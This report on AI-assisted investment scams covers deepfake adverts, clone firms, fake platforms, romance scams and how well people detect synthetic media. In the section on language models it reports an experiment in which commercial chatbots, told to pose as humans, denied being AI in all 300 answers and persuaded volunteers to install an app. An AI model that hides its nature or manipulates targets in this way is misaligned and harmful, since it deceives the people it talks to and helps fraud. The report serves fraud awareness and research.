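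Readers can also check the person's own website and accounts. Lewis states on his website that he never promotes investments, so any advert that shows him promoting one is fake. Other well-known people may have posted a warning about the particular scam. The absence of a warning doesn't prove much, because they may not know about the scam yet. Fakes also return after removal. Fogle told OCCRP that Facebook took down the false articles about him after a letter from his lawyers, but they soon reappeared.

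A viewer also has to find those accounts independently. In Sweden the scammers set up the profiles, so anyone who followed the advert to "Gabriel Mellqvist" was reading the scammers' posts. It is safer to start from the website of the person's employer or programme and follow its links.

The account that posted an advert can reveal a scam, but it can't show that an offer is genuine. The page behind the Tate advert gave an address that belonged to a different company in London. Ramsey found that the page had 69 positive reviews. Of these, 64 appeared on the same day, and all but one of the 69 contained no words. The advertiser behind the "Ashvale Cryptics" posts had last posted in 2021, and Cavaglieri suspected that somebody had taken over an old account. An account with years of ordinary history may therefore be stolen.

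The link is often better evidence of a scam than the video. A real BBC story is on the BBC's own web address, and Bank of Scotland lists interview-style articles on unfamiliar websites among its warning signs. The site behind the Quantum AI adverts made visitors watch another promotional video, invited them to check for "available spots", and then showed them the usual registration form. Its owners had created it on 19 November 2025, only a few months before Ramsey found the adverts. A link may instead open a private chat group, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for a well-known business leader to give strangers share tips there.

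## Judging websites, documents and copied firms

A scam advert usually links to the website of a firm that the scammers have either copied or invented. AI helps much less with copying a firm than with inventing one, because scammers could easily reuse a real firm's text, layout and reputation long before generative AI. An invented firm needs original text, pictures of staff and some evidence of satisfied customers, and AI can now produce all of these.

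### Websites of invented firms

A convincing website for an invented firm used to require a designer and someone who could write fluently about finance in the target's language. Scammers who skimped on either ended up with spelling mistakes, odd phrases or a crude layout. But even before AI, scammers could spread the cost of good design and writing over many brands, as the operator of the 81 platforms that OCCRP traced probably did.

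Large language models take most of the work out of writing scam material. Scammers can use them to correct grammar and formatting, make the tone more natural and keep changing the wording, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a report by the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's investment market regulator. Clean English is therefore no longer a reason to trust a site, and it was never a very good one, since plenty of honest small firms have typing errors on their websites.

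Changing the wording also makes it harder to identify a scam by searching for its text. Pasting a suspicious sentence into a search engine could sometimes bring up the same sentence on other scam sites, perhaps with a warning from a victim. If AI has reworded the text for each site, the search finds no matches and the firm looks original.

AI also makes it easier to replace a site after it is taken down. On 19 June 2025 the FCA published warnings about "NivarioTrader" and "ValatrixTrader 19", among others. Somebody seems to have reused a formula for the names, and the "19" looks like part of a series, though the FCA didn't link the two. Scammers could always put a new name on an old site, but with AI they can easily give each replacement its own text and pictures.

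People can rarely tell from a polished website whether AI helped to make it, because ready-made designs look professional too. The City of London Police said that criminals increasingly use "AI-generated videos, deepfake endorsements and cloned websites", but the cloned websites may not involve AI, since copying a site doesn't require it. The National Assessment Centre said more directly that investment fraudsters use generative AI to produce websites, though outsiders can't check the intelligence behind that statement.

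### Articles, reviews and documents

Before AI, scammers needed a writer who could imitate a newspaper for several paragraphs to produce a fake news story. AI lets them produce a version for every country, newspaper and celebrity. The OSC cites research in which readers couldn't distinguish AI-written news articles from human ones, so the quality of the writing is weak evidence of whether a story is real.

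Financial experts cited by the OSC expect scammers to generate academic articles and "white papers" that explain at length how an investment supposedly works. Most investors can't assess the technical argument, so they may judge a white paper by its length, charts and references, which AI can produce in minutes. Looking up two or three of the references is a better test than reading the whole document, because an invented study won't appear in the journal cited for it. But scammers can also cite real studies, so genuine references don't prove that the investment is genuine.

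Fake reviews used to be either expensive or crude. Almost all the reviews on the page behind the Andrew Tate advert had no text. A language model could have written a different story for each reviewer, and scammers can spread out the dates so the reviews don't all appear at once.

Firm evidence exists that scammers use AI to write posts promoting false investments. In 2023 researchers at Indiana University found 1,140 accounts on X that used a large language model to write posts, and some of these accounts tried to draw people into fraudulent cryptocurrencies. According to the OSC, the researchers identified the network, which they called Fox8, only because its operators had made mistakes. Confirmed cases like this probably come mostly from careless scammers, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

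The Fox8 accounts used photographs stolen from real people. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, can sometimes trace a stolen photograph to its owner, but not an AI-generated face, which has no original. If a search finds no other copies of the photograph of a firm's "head of trading", he may be a private person or may not exist.

Sellers may also send contracts, licences, share certificates and account statements. Bank of Scotland warns that fraudsters copy the paperwork of existing companies. They can change the name on a genuine certificate without AI, but AI makes it easier to invent a full set of documents with matching details. Qurium found AI-generated photographs in advisers' fake passports, which is firm evidence of actual use in at least one case. The only way to check a certificate is to ask the organisation that supposedly issued it, using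 contact details that don't come from the certificate.

### Clone firms

Scammers have copied authorised firms for at least a decade. According to the FCA's guide *Clone firms and individuals* (2016, last updated May 2025), they often use a firm's name and address, or the firm reference number (FRN) that identifies it on the FCA's register, and sometimes copy its whole website with small changes.

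Scammers can copy anything that describes a firm, but they must change at least one of the details people use to contact or pay it, so that calls and payments reach them instead. They may change the telephone number, email address, web address or bank account. Some use an email address that closely resembles the firm's, or one from a free provider such as Gmail.

Searching for the firm's name or FRN therefore gives false reassurance. Both searches bring up the same genuine record, whose address, FRN and permissions match what the caller said, but neither shows whether the caller works for the firm. To check that, the customer has to ring the number on the FCA's record, not the one the caller gave.

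The FCA says scammers sometimes send people to the genuine firm's website but give them different contact details. Checking the website won't reveal the scam, because the site is real. If the customer notices that the phone numbers differ, the scammers may say that the FCA's records are out of date. The FCA says this is unlikely because it updates its records about every 24 hours. An honest firm would have little reason to object to a call through its listed number, so this excuse is a strong sign of a scam.

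An FCA warning about a clone of Clark Financial Advisory Limited shows how real and false details fit together. The clone gave an address in Tower 42, a City of London skyscraper, along with three telephone numbers and two web addresses. The web addresses used a shortened form of the firm's name, and one seemed to lead to a trading platform.

Another clone used the name of a real company, Finance Technologies Ltd, while posing as a real authorised firm, Everything Financial Technologies Ltd. The FCA said the clone had no connection with either. A cautious investor could have found the first name at Companies House, the UK's company register, and the second on the FCA's register, and might have thought the similar names belonged to one business.

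A third used the name and registered office of UK Finance Online Limited, a real company that was once registered with the FCA. This company is not UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Someone who searched for the company's name would have needed to notice that its registration had ended.

Scammers also copy famous firms. In June 2026 they were contacting people while posing as the private bank Coutts, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warns of Coutts clone* (2026). In November they used a fake website and email to pose as the investment manager Octopus Investments, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warns of Octopus Investments clone firm* (2026). People may see less reason to check a firm whose name they already know.

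Scammers also impersonate the FCA itself. The FCA issued three alerts about this in three months, the last about a fraudulent website (Kenning, 2026, *Fraud website latest addition to growing list of FCA fakes*). A seller's link to "our FCA entry" could lead to a fake register, so it is safer to find the FCA's website independently.

AI could help scammers write emails in the real firm's usual style or produce more versions of its website, but clones are convincing mainly because most of their details are true.

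### The FCA's warnings about clones and unauthorised firms

The FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Crypto accounted for 1,528 of them, about two-thirds, according to the FCA's *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Issues 36 Warnings on Unauthorized and Clone Firms* reported on 4 December 2026 that the regulator had issued 36 warnings in seven days. The 2025 average was about 45 a week, but a single week is weak evidence of a trend.

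The latest official figures for clones seem to be from late 2024. The table combines the FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q3* and *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* with an earlier quarter, probably in 2022, from MoneyAge's *FCA clamps down on rogue financial promotions*. The last column is the number of warnings multiplied by the clone share.

| Quarter | Warnings | Clone share | Clone warnings |
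|---|---|---|---|
| July–September, probably 2022 | 303 | over 20% | over 60 |
| July–September 2024 | 552 | 12% | about 66 |
| October–December 2024 | 584 | 11% | about 64 |

The number of clone warnings hardly changed, but their share of all warnings fell by nearly half because the FCA issued many more warnings about other firms.

This may partly reflect how the FCA searches. In 2024 it used data tools to assess around 480,000 new websites, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025). Staff then reviewed about 3,700 websites and social media platforms, which led to more than 1,600 of that year's 2,240 warnings. A search for new websites will miss scammers who telephone people and direct them to the genuine firm's site. The number of warnings also doesn't show how many people each clone deceived.

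Tesseract's *A live list with no memory*, an unofficial analysis of the warnings still on the FCA's website, puts the clone share higher, at 18.3%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the analysis covers warnings from many years, including years when clones probably made up more of the total.

Tesseract also counted warnings by year. They rose almost fourfold between 2019 and 2023, but most of the increase had come by the end of 2022, only a month after ChatGPT's release. The FCA's own totals have changed little since 2023, from 2,286 that year to 2,329 in 2025. The warnings therefore don't show that generative AI has led to many more scam sites, but the count might not reflect such an increase, because it depends on how many sites the FCA's staff can review.

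An FCA warning is strong evidence against a firm, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the firm is genuine. The FCA can't warn about a site until it finds it, and a new site may take payments before then. Clone warnings list the false telephone numbers and web addresses that the FCA knows about, but scammers change these over time, so a number that isn't listed may be a newer false one.

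### False trading platforms

A false trading platform is a website or app that looks like a customer's account with a broker. The balance on a real platform records money and investments that the broker or another institution holds for the customer, but scammers control the balance on a false one and can show investments that don't exist.

Some of what the victim sees may still be accurate. A platform could show the real price of Bitcoin beside a purchase that never happened. Checking its chart against another site's would confirm the price, but wouldn't show that anyone had bought any Bitcoin.

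Building such software from scratch takes skill, but scammers can use one platform under many names, and fake platforms existed before today's generative AI. AI can now write software, so building a platform or changing its appearance probably takes less work than it did. A crude or broken trading screen is therefore becoming a less common warning sign. However, there is much less evidence that scammers use AI to build or restyle platforms than to make videos, and a smooth trading screen doesn't prove that they did.

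Many victims understandably treat a successful withdrawal as a test of the platform. Suppose someone pays in £250, sees the balance rise to £400 and withdraws £50. The scammers have returned some of the victim's own money and kept £200, and the withdrawal may persuade the victim to deposit another £10,000.

Larger withdrawals don't prove that an investment is genuine either. In a Ponzi scheme, the operators pay earlier investors with money from later ones, so some people can withdraw everything they paid in plus a profit. A withdrawal shows only that the operators were willing to pay that amount at that time.

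A request for more money is a stronger sign of fraud. Bank of Scotland lists "unlock", "tax" and "liquidity" fees among the signs of a false platform. A genuine broker can normally deduct its charges from the customer's balance, and UK investors pay capital gains tax to the tax authority, not to a trading platform. If a platform demands a new payment before it will release a customer's money, the customer should assume that the balance is fictitious and pay nothing more.

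Other scammers use a genuine platform. According to Bank of Scotland, they may ask someone to open an account and share the login details, or open one in that person's name without permission. The platform's operator and the account balance may both be real, but the scammers control the account. Checking the platform would reveal nothing wrong, so the customer also has to check whoever recommended it or offers to manage the account.

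### Offers of "AI trading"

Scammers also use AI as a selling point, offering a trading robot or algorithm that supposedly predicts markets and makes money automatically. The OSC says these robots often don't exist or can't do what the sellers promise, and the scammers may have no sophisticated technology.

Genuine investment firms use AI to look for patterns in market data, which makes scammers' offers of AI trading plausible. Someone who promises very high returns would normally have to explain where the money comes from, but a scammer selling a trading robot can say that the algorithm is secret or too complicated to explain.

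YieldTrust.ai, an app that Texas regulators acted against in 2023, claimed to use "quantum AI". Its promoters said it could make 70 times as many trades as any human trader, with 25 times the profit, and told new investors to expect up to 2.2% a day. At that rate, with all profits reinvested, $1,000 would grow to about $2.8 million in a year. Anyone who had such a program could get rich with a small amount of their own money and would not need customers.

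Scammers use claims about AI in several kinds of scheme. Some say an algorithm chose the share or cryptocurrency they are promoting in a pump and dump. Others imitate the website or app of a genuine AI company and disappear with the deposits. In December 2023 the US Department of Justice charged two men with running a cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme that took more than $25 million from investors by promising them profits from an AI trading robot. The men allegedly went back to the victims and asked them to pay a fictitious "Federal Crypto Reserve" to recover their losses.

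In 2024 the OSC described "quantum AI" as a common label for this type of scheme, so the Quantum AI adverts that used Martin Lewis in 2023 and Andrew Tate in 2026 may have come from unrelated scammers.

The FCA's November 2026 release doesn't mention "AI trading", but some adults in its survey who believed they had seen a promotion that used AI may have meant an advert for a trading robot.

A guaranteed return is a better warning sign than a mention of AI. Even a good trading program can lose money, because prices respond to events that nobody predicted. Bank of Scotland treats any offer that guarantees a return as suspicious, and the FCA tells people to be extremely cautious about returns that sound unrealistic. Both warnings also apply when a human does the trading, so an investor can reject such an offer without understanding the technology.

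## Judging the messages and calls that follow

Victims usually lose only a small part of the total on the day they register. A first payment of $250 (about £190) is just over 1% of the roughly £14,900 lost in UK Finance's average investment scam case in 2025. They lose the rest over the following weeks or months, as someone they have come to trust suggests larger and larger payments. That person may be an "adviser" who rings every few days, the leader of a messaging group that shares investment tips, or a new romantic interest.

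Losses to all kinds of authorised push payment fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

### How a scammer builds trust

In a romance-led investment scam, the victim may never see an advert. A stranger sends a text that seems meant for somebody else, or gets in touch through a dating site, and mentions investing only after a friendship or romance has begun. According to FStech, the City of London Police received 10,784 reports of romance fraud in 2025, with losses of more than £102 million. The police said many cases now include a fake investment. The average loss was about £9,500, and victims aged 55 to 74 lost nearly half of the total.

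The most detailed account of how these scams work is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job, and 30 were managers, money launderers or specialists.

One worker had to find out each target's age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Scammers drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, so if a target is still receiving affectionate messages after a month, the scammers have probably decided that the target has enough money and trusts them.

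Scammers also choose characters who don't seem to need money. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and occasionally made small investments. The survivor's managers had picked that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it.

Once the target trusts this character, the worker hands the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces the trading platform and manages the payments. The person who chatted with the victim for weeks may therefore never have asked for anything, which victims can easily mistake for a sign of honesty.

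### What language models change

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also began asking insiders about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said workers used a commercial chatbot every day. Workers routinely pasted in a rough draft and had the chatbot rewrite it in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate messages and to draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages.

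The target sees fluent English, a steady tone and replies that mention details from last week's conversation. Forgetting such details used to suggest that a stranger was talking to many people at once, but a chatbot can now supply them. A contact who writes polished English but speaks it haltingly on the phone may be using AI, but many honest people also use AI to write in a second language.

AI also lets one worker handle more conversations. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. UK Finance says AI helps criminals send large numbers of messages, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026).

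The same ability could fill a messaging group with invented investors. One member might ask a nervous question, another post a screenshot of a profit, and a third thank the group's leader. Scammers could always do this by running several accounts themselves, but a language model can give each member a different style and keep all of them talking. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in investment groups. In any case, agreement in a group set up by a stranger is very weak evidence that an investment is real, because even the genuine members may be victims looking at false profits.

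Asking whether the other person is an AI doesn't help much. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to stay in character as a human, then asked each one five versions of that question, 20 times per version. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. The researchers suggest giving the contact a task that people do better than language models, such as counting objects. That test will probably become less reliable as models improve, and a human scammer would pass it.

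### Experiments that compare AI with people

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win someone's trust on its own. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. The volunteers chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for a week, without knowing that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a daily plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

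The AI persuaded ten of the 22 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, with one calling it "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

A difference of six people is weak evidence for a claim about fraud. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. The apps were also free, so the experiment didn't test whether volunteers would send money. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, nonetheless treats the result as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators.

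The experiment is better evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. Another volunteer suspected AI because the replies were so caring, but believed the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, probably because they now saw its earlier mistakes differently.

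In a much larger experiment with real money, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted by text with an AI seeking donations, 1,019 with a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, and 341 with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with that last group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the fundraising AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

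This doesn't mean that AI would make a scam three times as profitable. The participants were giving part of a pound they had just received to a charity most of them had probably heard of. A fraud victim sends savings to an unfamiliar firm, often after many conversations, and may have a bank or a relative advising against it.

The researchers' experiments on political opinions give a better idea of what might apply to scams. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A scammer who uses AI to imitate a person has to keep to much the same limit, because a 300-word reply within a second would look suspicious.

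Those debaters, however, shifted opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, so an AI writing at human speed could still be about twice as persuasive as an untrained worker. It would also keep its speed advantage if the scammers openly presented it as the platform's "AI assistant".

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. False claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. This probably applies to fraud too, since a scammer can invent as many facts about an investment as they need.

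The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later. But a fraud victim can't undo a transfer by changing their mind, and the fake adviser keeps calling in the meantime.

### Cloned voices and altered video calls

Those experiments used only text, but many investment scammers work largely by telephone. A voice clone is of little use to a scammer posing as an adviser the target has never heard, because there is no familiar voice to imitate. Cloning matters when the caller claims to be someone the target knows, such as the celebrity in the advert or a friend who has supposedly made money on the platform. According to City AM, UK Finance says criminals use AI to mimic friends and family, but UK Finance doesn't say how often they do this to sell investments. A good clone can be hard to recognise by ear, so a target who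 gets a call like this from an apparent friend should hang up and ring the friend's usual number.

The caller's number is weak evidence too. The National Assessment Centre says internet telephone services let criminals appear to call from a particular country and quickly replace any number that gets blocked. A UK number therefore doesn't show that the caller is in the UK.

A video call doesn't prove that an online partner is genuine, though the police advice to be wary of a partner who avoids such calls is still good. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers routinely hold brief "verification" calls in which software replaces the worker's face with the one in the profile photographs. Some operations use a stand-in instead, so the video contains no face swap to detect.

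An unexpected question can expose a recording. According to Ashraf, the video meeting that led a finance worker to transfer £20 million of company money used pre-recorded fakes, which couldn't have answered one. But a scam worker whose face is altered during a live call can answer any question, so a natural conversation shows only that a live person is on the call. A contact of several months who will only appear for a minute or two at a time is a bad sign, though shyness or a poor connection could explain it.

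### How much of the work people still do

The call centres in the Scam Empire leak employed hundreds of people, and the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied also depend on large workforces. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust. The researchers describe this work as ready for automation because it consists mostly of scripted text. But the figure covers only one division, and it doesn't show how many of these workers AI has replaced or could replace.

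None of the insiders reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI model to run the conversations. Senior staff also kept control of the final stage, when the victim makes large payments, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

These interviews ended in 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and the cost comparison may have changed. However, the National Assessment Centre reported in March 2026 that compounds using forced labour were spreading beyond Southeast Asia, which would be surprising if AI had already made most of their workers unnecessary. By late 2026 AI probably writes a larger share of the messages than the interviews suggest, but there is no good evidence that it has replaced most of the workers.

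Proof that a human is on the other end is therefore no reassurance to the target. Most likely, a person still sends the messages, which an AI has drafted or polished, and a more experienced person then asks for the money.

### Recovery fraud and callers who pose as the FCA

Recovery fraud may begin once the victim has stopped paying. The FCA warns that the scammers may offer to buy back the worthless investment for a fee, rather than promise to retrieve the money. The new caller may know the platform's name, the payment dates and the exact loss. The original scammers have the same information, so it does not prove that the caller is an investigator, though victims may think it does.

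Some of these callers pose as the regulator. The FCA (2025) received 4,465 reports of fake FCA scams in the first half of 2025, and 480 of the people targeted had sent money. In the whole of 2024 it received 10,379 reports, and 991 people paid. Compared with half the 2024 totals, reports were down about 14%, but the number of people who paid had hardly changed. The FCA doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

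Recovery fraud is only part of that total. Some callers said the FCA had recovered money from a crypto wallet opened illegally in the victim's name, and some emails demanded payment of a supposed court judgment. Almost two-thirds of the reports came from people aged 56 or over. The count covers only people who contacted the FCA's helpline, so it misses anyone who still believes the caller was genuine. It also doesn't show how many of the scammers used AI.

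Impersonators were still active in 2026. Mortgage Soup's *FCA warns firms as fake communications continue to rise* (2026) describes letters sent to financial firms in the name of Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, about a supervisory review that didn't exist. Other scammers sent texts about a supposed data breach and urged people to ring a number. AI could help scammers write such messages, but they don't need it. The FCA's *Alert for firms* lists fake emails from as early as November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

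The usual ways of checking who is calling can fail. The BVRLA, the vehicle rental industry's trade body, warns in *Beware of fraudsters posing as the FCA* that some scammers use the names of real FCA employees and make the FCA's switchboard number appear on the target's phone. Others copy the FCA's website and alter the copied warning pages to make a scam firm look authorised. Their email addresses can look almost right, with an extra word such as "secure" in front of "fca".

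The request is easier to judge than the caller. The FCA says it never asks people to transfer money to it or to give it bank PINs or passwords, so anyone who makes such a request in its name is a scammer, however convincing the voice or letter.

### Warning signs that don't depend on spotting AI

Ashraf argues that people should pause before paying and check through a separate channel, instead of trying to recognise fakes. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether this prevents losses. But the approach has the advantage of working equally well against an AI, a human or a mixture of the two.

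Coaching on what to tell the bank is probably the strongest sign of a scam. Banks ask about a payment to find out whether the customer is being deceived. An adviser who suggests saying the money is for building work is trying to defeat that check, and it is very hard to think of an honest reason to do this.

Requests for secrecy are nearly as bad. A genuine adviser keeps a client's affairs confidential, but has no reason to ask the client to hide an investment from a spouse or adult child. Scammers may present secrecy as privacy, for example when they ask a target to move from a dating site to an encrypted messaging app. Many honest people also prefer those apps, so that request alone is weak evidence of a scam.

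Which? also warns about pressure to act quickly. This is a weaker sign of a scam because real offers can have deadlines, and a patient scammer may apply no pressure for weeks. It matters more when the deadline leaves no time to check the firm or talk to anyone.

A fee to withdraw money is a strong sign of a scam, but it comes late. By then the victim may have paid in thousands of pounds and think one more fee is worth paying to get it all back.

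Much earlier, a target can offer to ring the adviser back on the number listed on Firm Checker. If the adviser objects, that is another sign of a scam. Ashraf predicts that criminals will respond to such checks by answering return calls with cloned voices. To do that, they would have to supply the number or take control of the firm's real line, so the check remains useful as long as the target gets the number from the FCA's own website.

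People can't verify a romantic interest by ringing a company. The police advise against sending money or cryptocurrency to anyone you haven't met in person, and the same rule makes sense for a platform that such a person recommends. It also helps to express doubts early and more than once. An honest friend will probably put up with them, and a scammer may decide that the target isn't worth the time.

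## How well people recognise AI fakes, and what the fakes cost them

In the survey that the FCA published with its November warning, 62% of UK adults thought they could recognise an investment scam that used AI, and 49% thought they could tell whether AI had generated or altered a video or voice recording of a well-known person. Researchers who test this ability mostly find it modest, though it depends heavily on the kind of fake.

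### What people believe about their own ability

Adults under 35 were the most confident. According to the text that Actuarial Post reprinted, 74% of them thought they could identify an AI investment scam, and 56% believed they had seen an AI-made investment promotion in the past year, compared with 33% of all adults. But only 38% of under-35s said they would check whether a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of over-65s.

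Overconfidence may partly explain this, since people who expect to recognise a scam on sight have less reason to look up the firm. But the published figures don't show whether the confident respondents were the ones who wouldn't check. Over-65s may instead have more savings to protect, or remember more warnings about pension scams.

The reprinted release doesn't give the sample size or survey dates. If the survey covered about 2,000 adults, as is typical, sampling error would be around 2 percentage points for the whole group and 4 for under-35s, which is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

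The bigger problem is that these answers only describe what people believe about their own skill. Someone who says they "could identify" a scam may mean every scam or only the clumsy ones. The 33% is also based only on what people believed, and it may include some who had seen a genuine firm's advert with an AI-made picture.

People may also overstate how careful they are. When the FCA launched Firm Checker, it reported that 60% of consumers said they always or usually verify emails, messages or calls before giving out personal or financial information. This figure is based on consumers' own accounts rather than observed behaviour.

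### Telling synthetic voices from real ones

The largest recent listening test was an online game. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 answers from 1,768 people, who heard one English clip at a time and decided whether it was real or fake. About half the clips were genuine, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. The game played clips from the most convincing systems more often. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and they learned the right answer after each decision.

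They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% that 472 people had recognised in a 2021 version of the game. But they accepted 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but are no worse at hearing the signs of synthetic speech.

That explanation is probably incomplete. If listeners had become more suspicious but no worse at telling real speech from fake, they would have called more clips fake, both real and fake ones, and so caught more fakes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tests, measures people's ability to tell the two apart separately from their readiness to answer "fake". By that method, listeners with the ability of the 2021 group and the suspicion of the 2026 group would have caught about 80% of the fakes. The 2026 group caught 71%, so they were worse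 at telling real speech from fake, and their extra suspicion hid most of the decline.

Better fakes may not explain all of that decline. The genuine clips in the two studies came from different collections, and the newer ones may be noisier or read more oddly, which would make them easier to mistake for fakes. The players also chose to take part, and most were fairly young.

Speech from commercial systems was the hardest to recognise, with players catching 61.3% of it, compared with 75.4% of the speech from an older type of system. Commercial voices are easy to obtain, so the average across all 138 systems probably overstates people's chances of recognising a current voice clone. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such voices, so it would be useful for researchers without that connection to repeat the comparison.

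A much smaller study came closer to a real scam call. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote 10-to-15-second openings for four scam calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. A human and a synthetic voice each read every script once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips. The 22 listeners correctly judged whether the voice was human or synthetic in only 37.5% of the clips.

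Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, which would give 50% with two possible answers. But listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so someone choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the score. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones.

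Many listeners took pauses, breathing and words like "um" as signs of a human. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and AI voices, so these signs couldn't tell them apart. Other listeners thought a very clear, smooth voice must be AI, or assumed that a bank would use an automated caller. Listeners often thought speakers who sounded flat were artificial, even when they were real people.

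The study used 22 listeners and four voices, too few for a reliable accuracy rate. But all 16 clips were the start of a scam, so even a listener who correctly recognised a human voice was hearing a fraudster's script.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, cites a study in which people took voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. In another study it cites, people took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for a human 77% of the time after five-minute text conversations. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to recognise than sound or text alone, so a target has fewer clues on the telephone or in a chat than when watching a video.

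### Telling AI faces and videos from real ones

People did much better with portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 faces, half of them real photographs and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants judged 85.2% correctly on average, with no time limit and no feedback during the main test.

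Accuracy fell with age, and the drop was steeper on phones than on computers. On phones it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, a gap of 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. On computers the same gap was about 9 points. Kim and Kim suggest that small screens may make an existing difficulty worse, though they didn't test this directly. Most people probably see investment adverts on a phone, so the computer results likely overstate how well people spot fake ones.

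Recognition also varied by image generator, with phone users recognising 88% of the Imagen portraits but only 80% of the ChatGPT ones. Both sets date from July 2025, and Kim and Kim call their result a snapshot of that moment. They recruited participants through social media and online communities, which may have attracted people already familiar with AI pictures. Pictures from newer generators may well be harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study of AI-made landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people did substantially worse with pictures from more advanced models.

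Video results vary even more. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged clips of historical scenes, films and nature. They recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture, 49% of those in which it had extended real footage beyond the original frame, and 43% of those it had made from a written description.

A low score on fakes can be misleading, because a viewer who calls every clip real will miss every fake, even the obvious ones. A more useful measure compares how often people call fake clips fake with how often they call genuine clips fake. If the two rates are the same, people can't tell the clips apart.

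In *DF26* (2026), participants called clips from the video model whose fakes were hardest to spot fake 25.2% of the time, and called genuine clips fake 24.0% of the time. The two sets of clips were closely matched because the model had generated its clips from the first frames of the same genuine videos.

The table makes this comparison for several of the tests. The figure for genuine portraits is a calculation from Kim and Kim's published averages.

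| What people judged | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2021 game | 73% | 27% |
| Speech, 2026 game (Müller and Choong) | 71% | 36% |
| Speech from commercial systems, 2026 game | 61% | 36% |
| ChatGPT portraits on phones (Kim and Kim) | 80% | about 15% |
| Video made from a written description (*Synthetic Realities*) | 43% | 36% |
| Hardest video model (*DF26*) | 25% | 24% |

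### Have fakes become harder to recognise?

The usual summary figure is lower than most of these results. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants. People gave the right answer 55.5% of the time across all kinds of fake, and 62% for sound. An average over so many kinds of fake is a poor guide to any particular one, and the studies are too old to include the latest tools.

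Headlines can also make similar results sound very different. In the Which? test, 70% of adults misjudged at least one of three clips. Someone who judges each clip correctly two times out of three will get all three right about 30% of the time. So the Which? result is consistent with an accuracy of about 67% per clip, close to the 68.7% that players achieved overall in the 2026 listening game.

The listening game gives the best evidence of change over time, because researchers ran it in much the same way in 2021 and 2026. The gap between the two rates in the table shrank from 46 points to 35, and it was only 25 for commercial voices. For video, the clearest sign of change is that the best model in *DF26* produced clips people couldn't distinguish from real ones. The animated pictures that people recognised easily in *Synthetic Realities* probably came from an older model by the same company,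 Lightricks. However, the two studies used different clips and viewers, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

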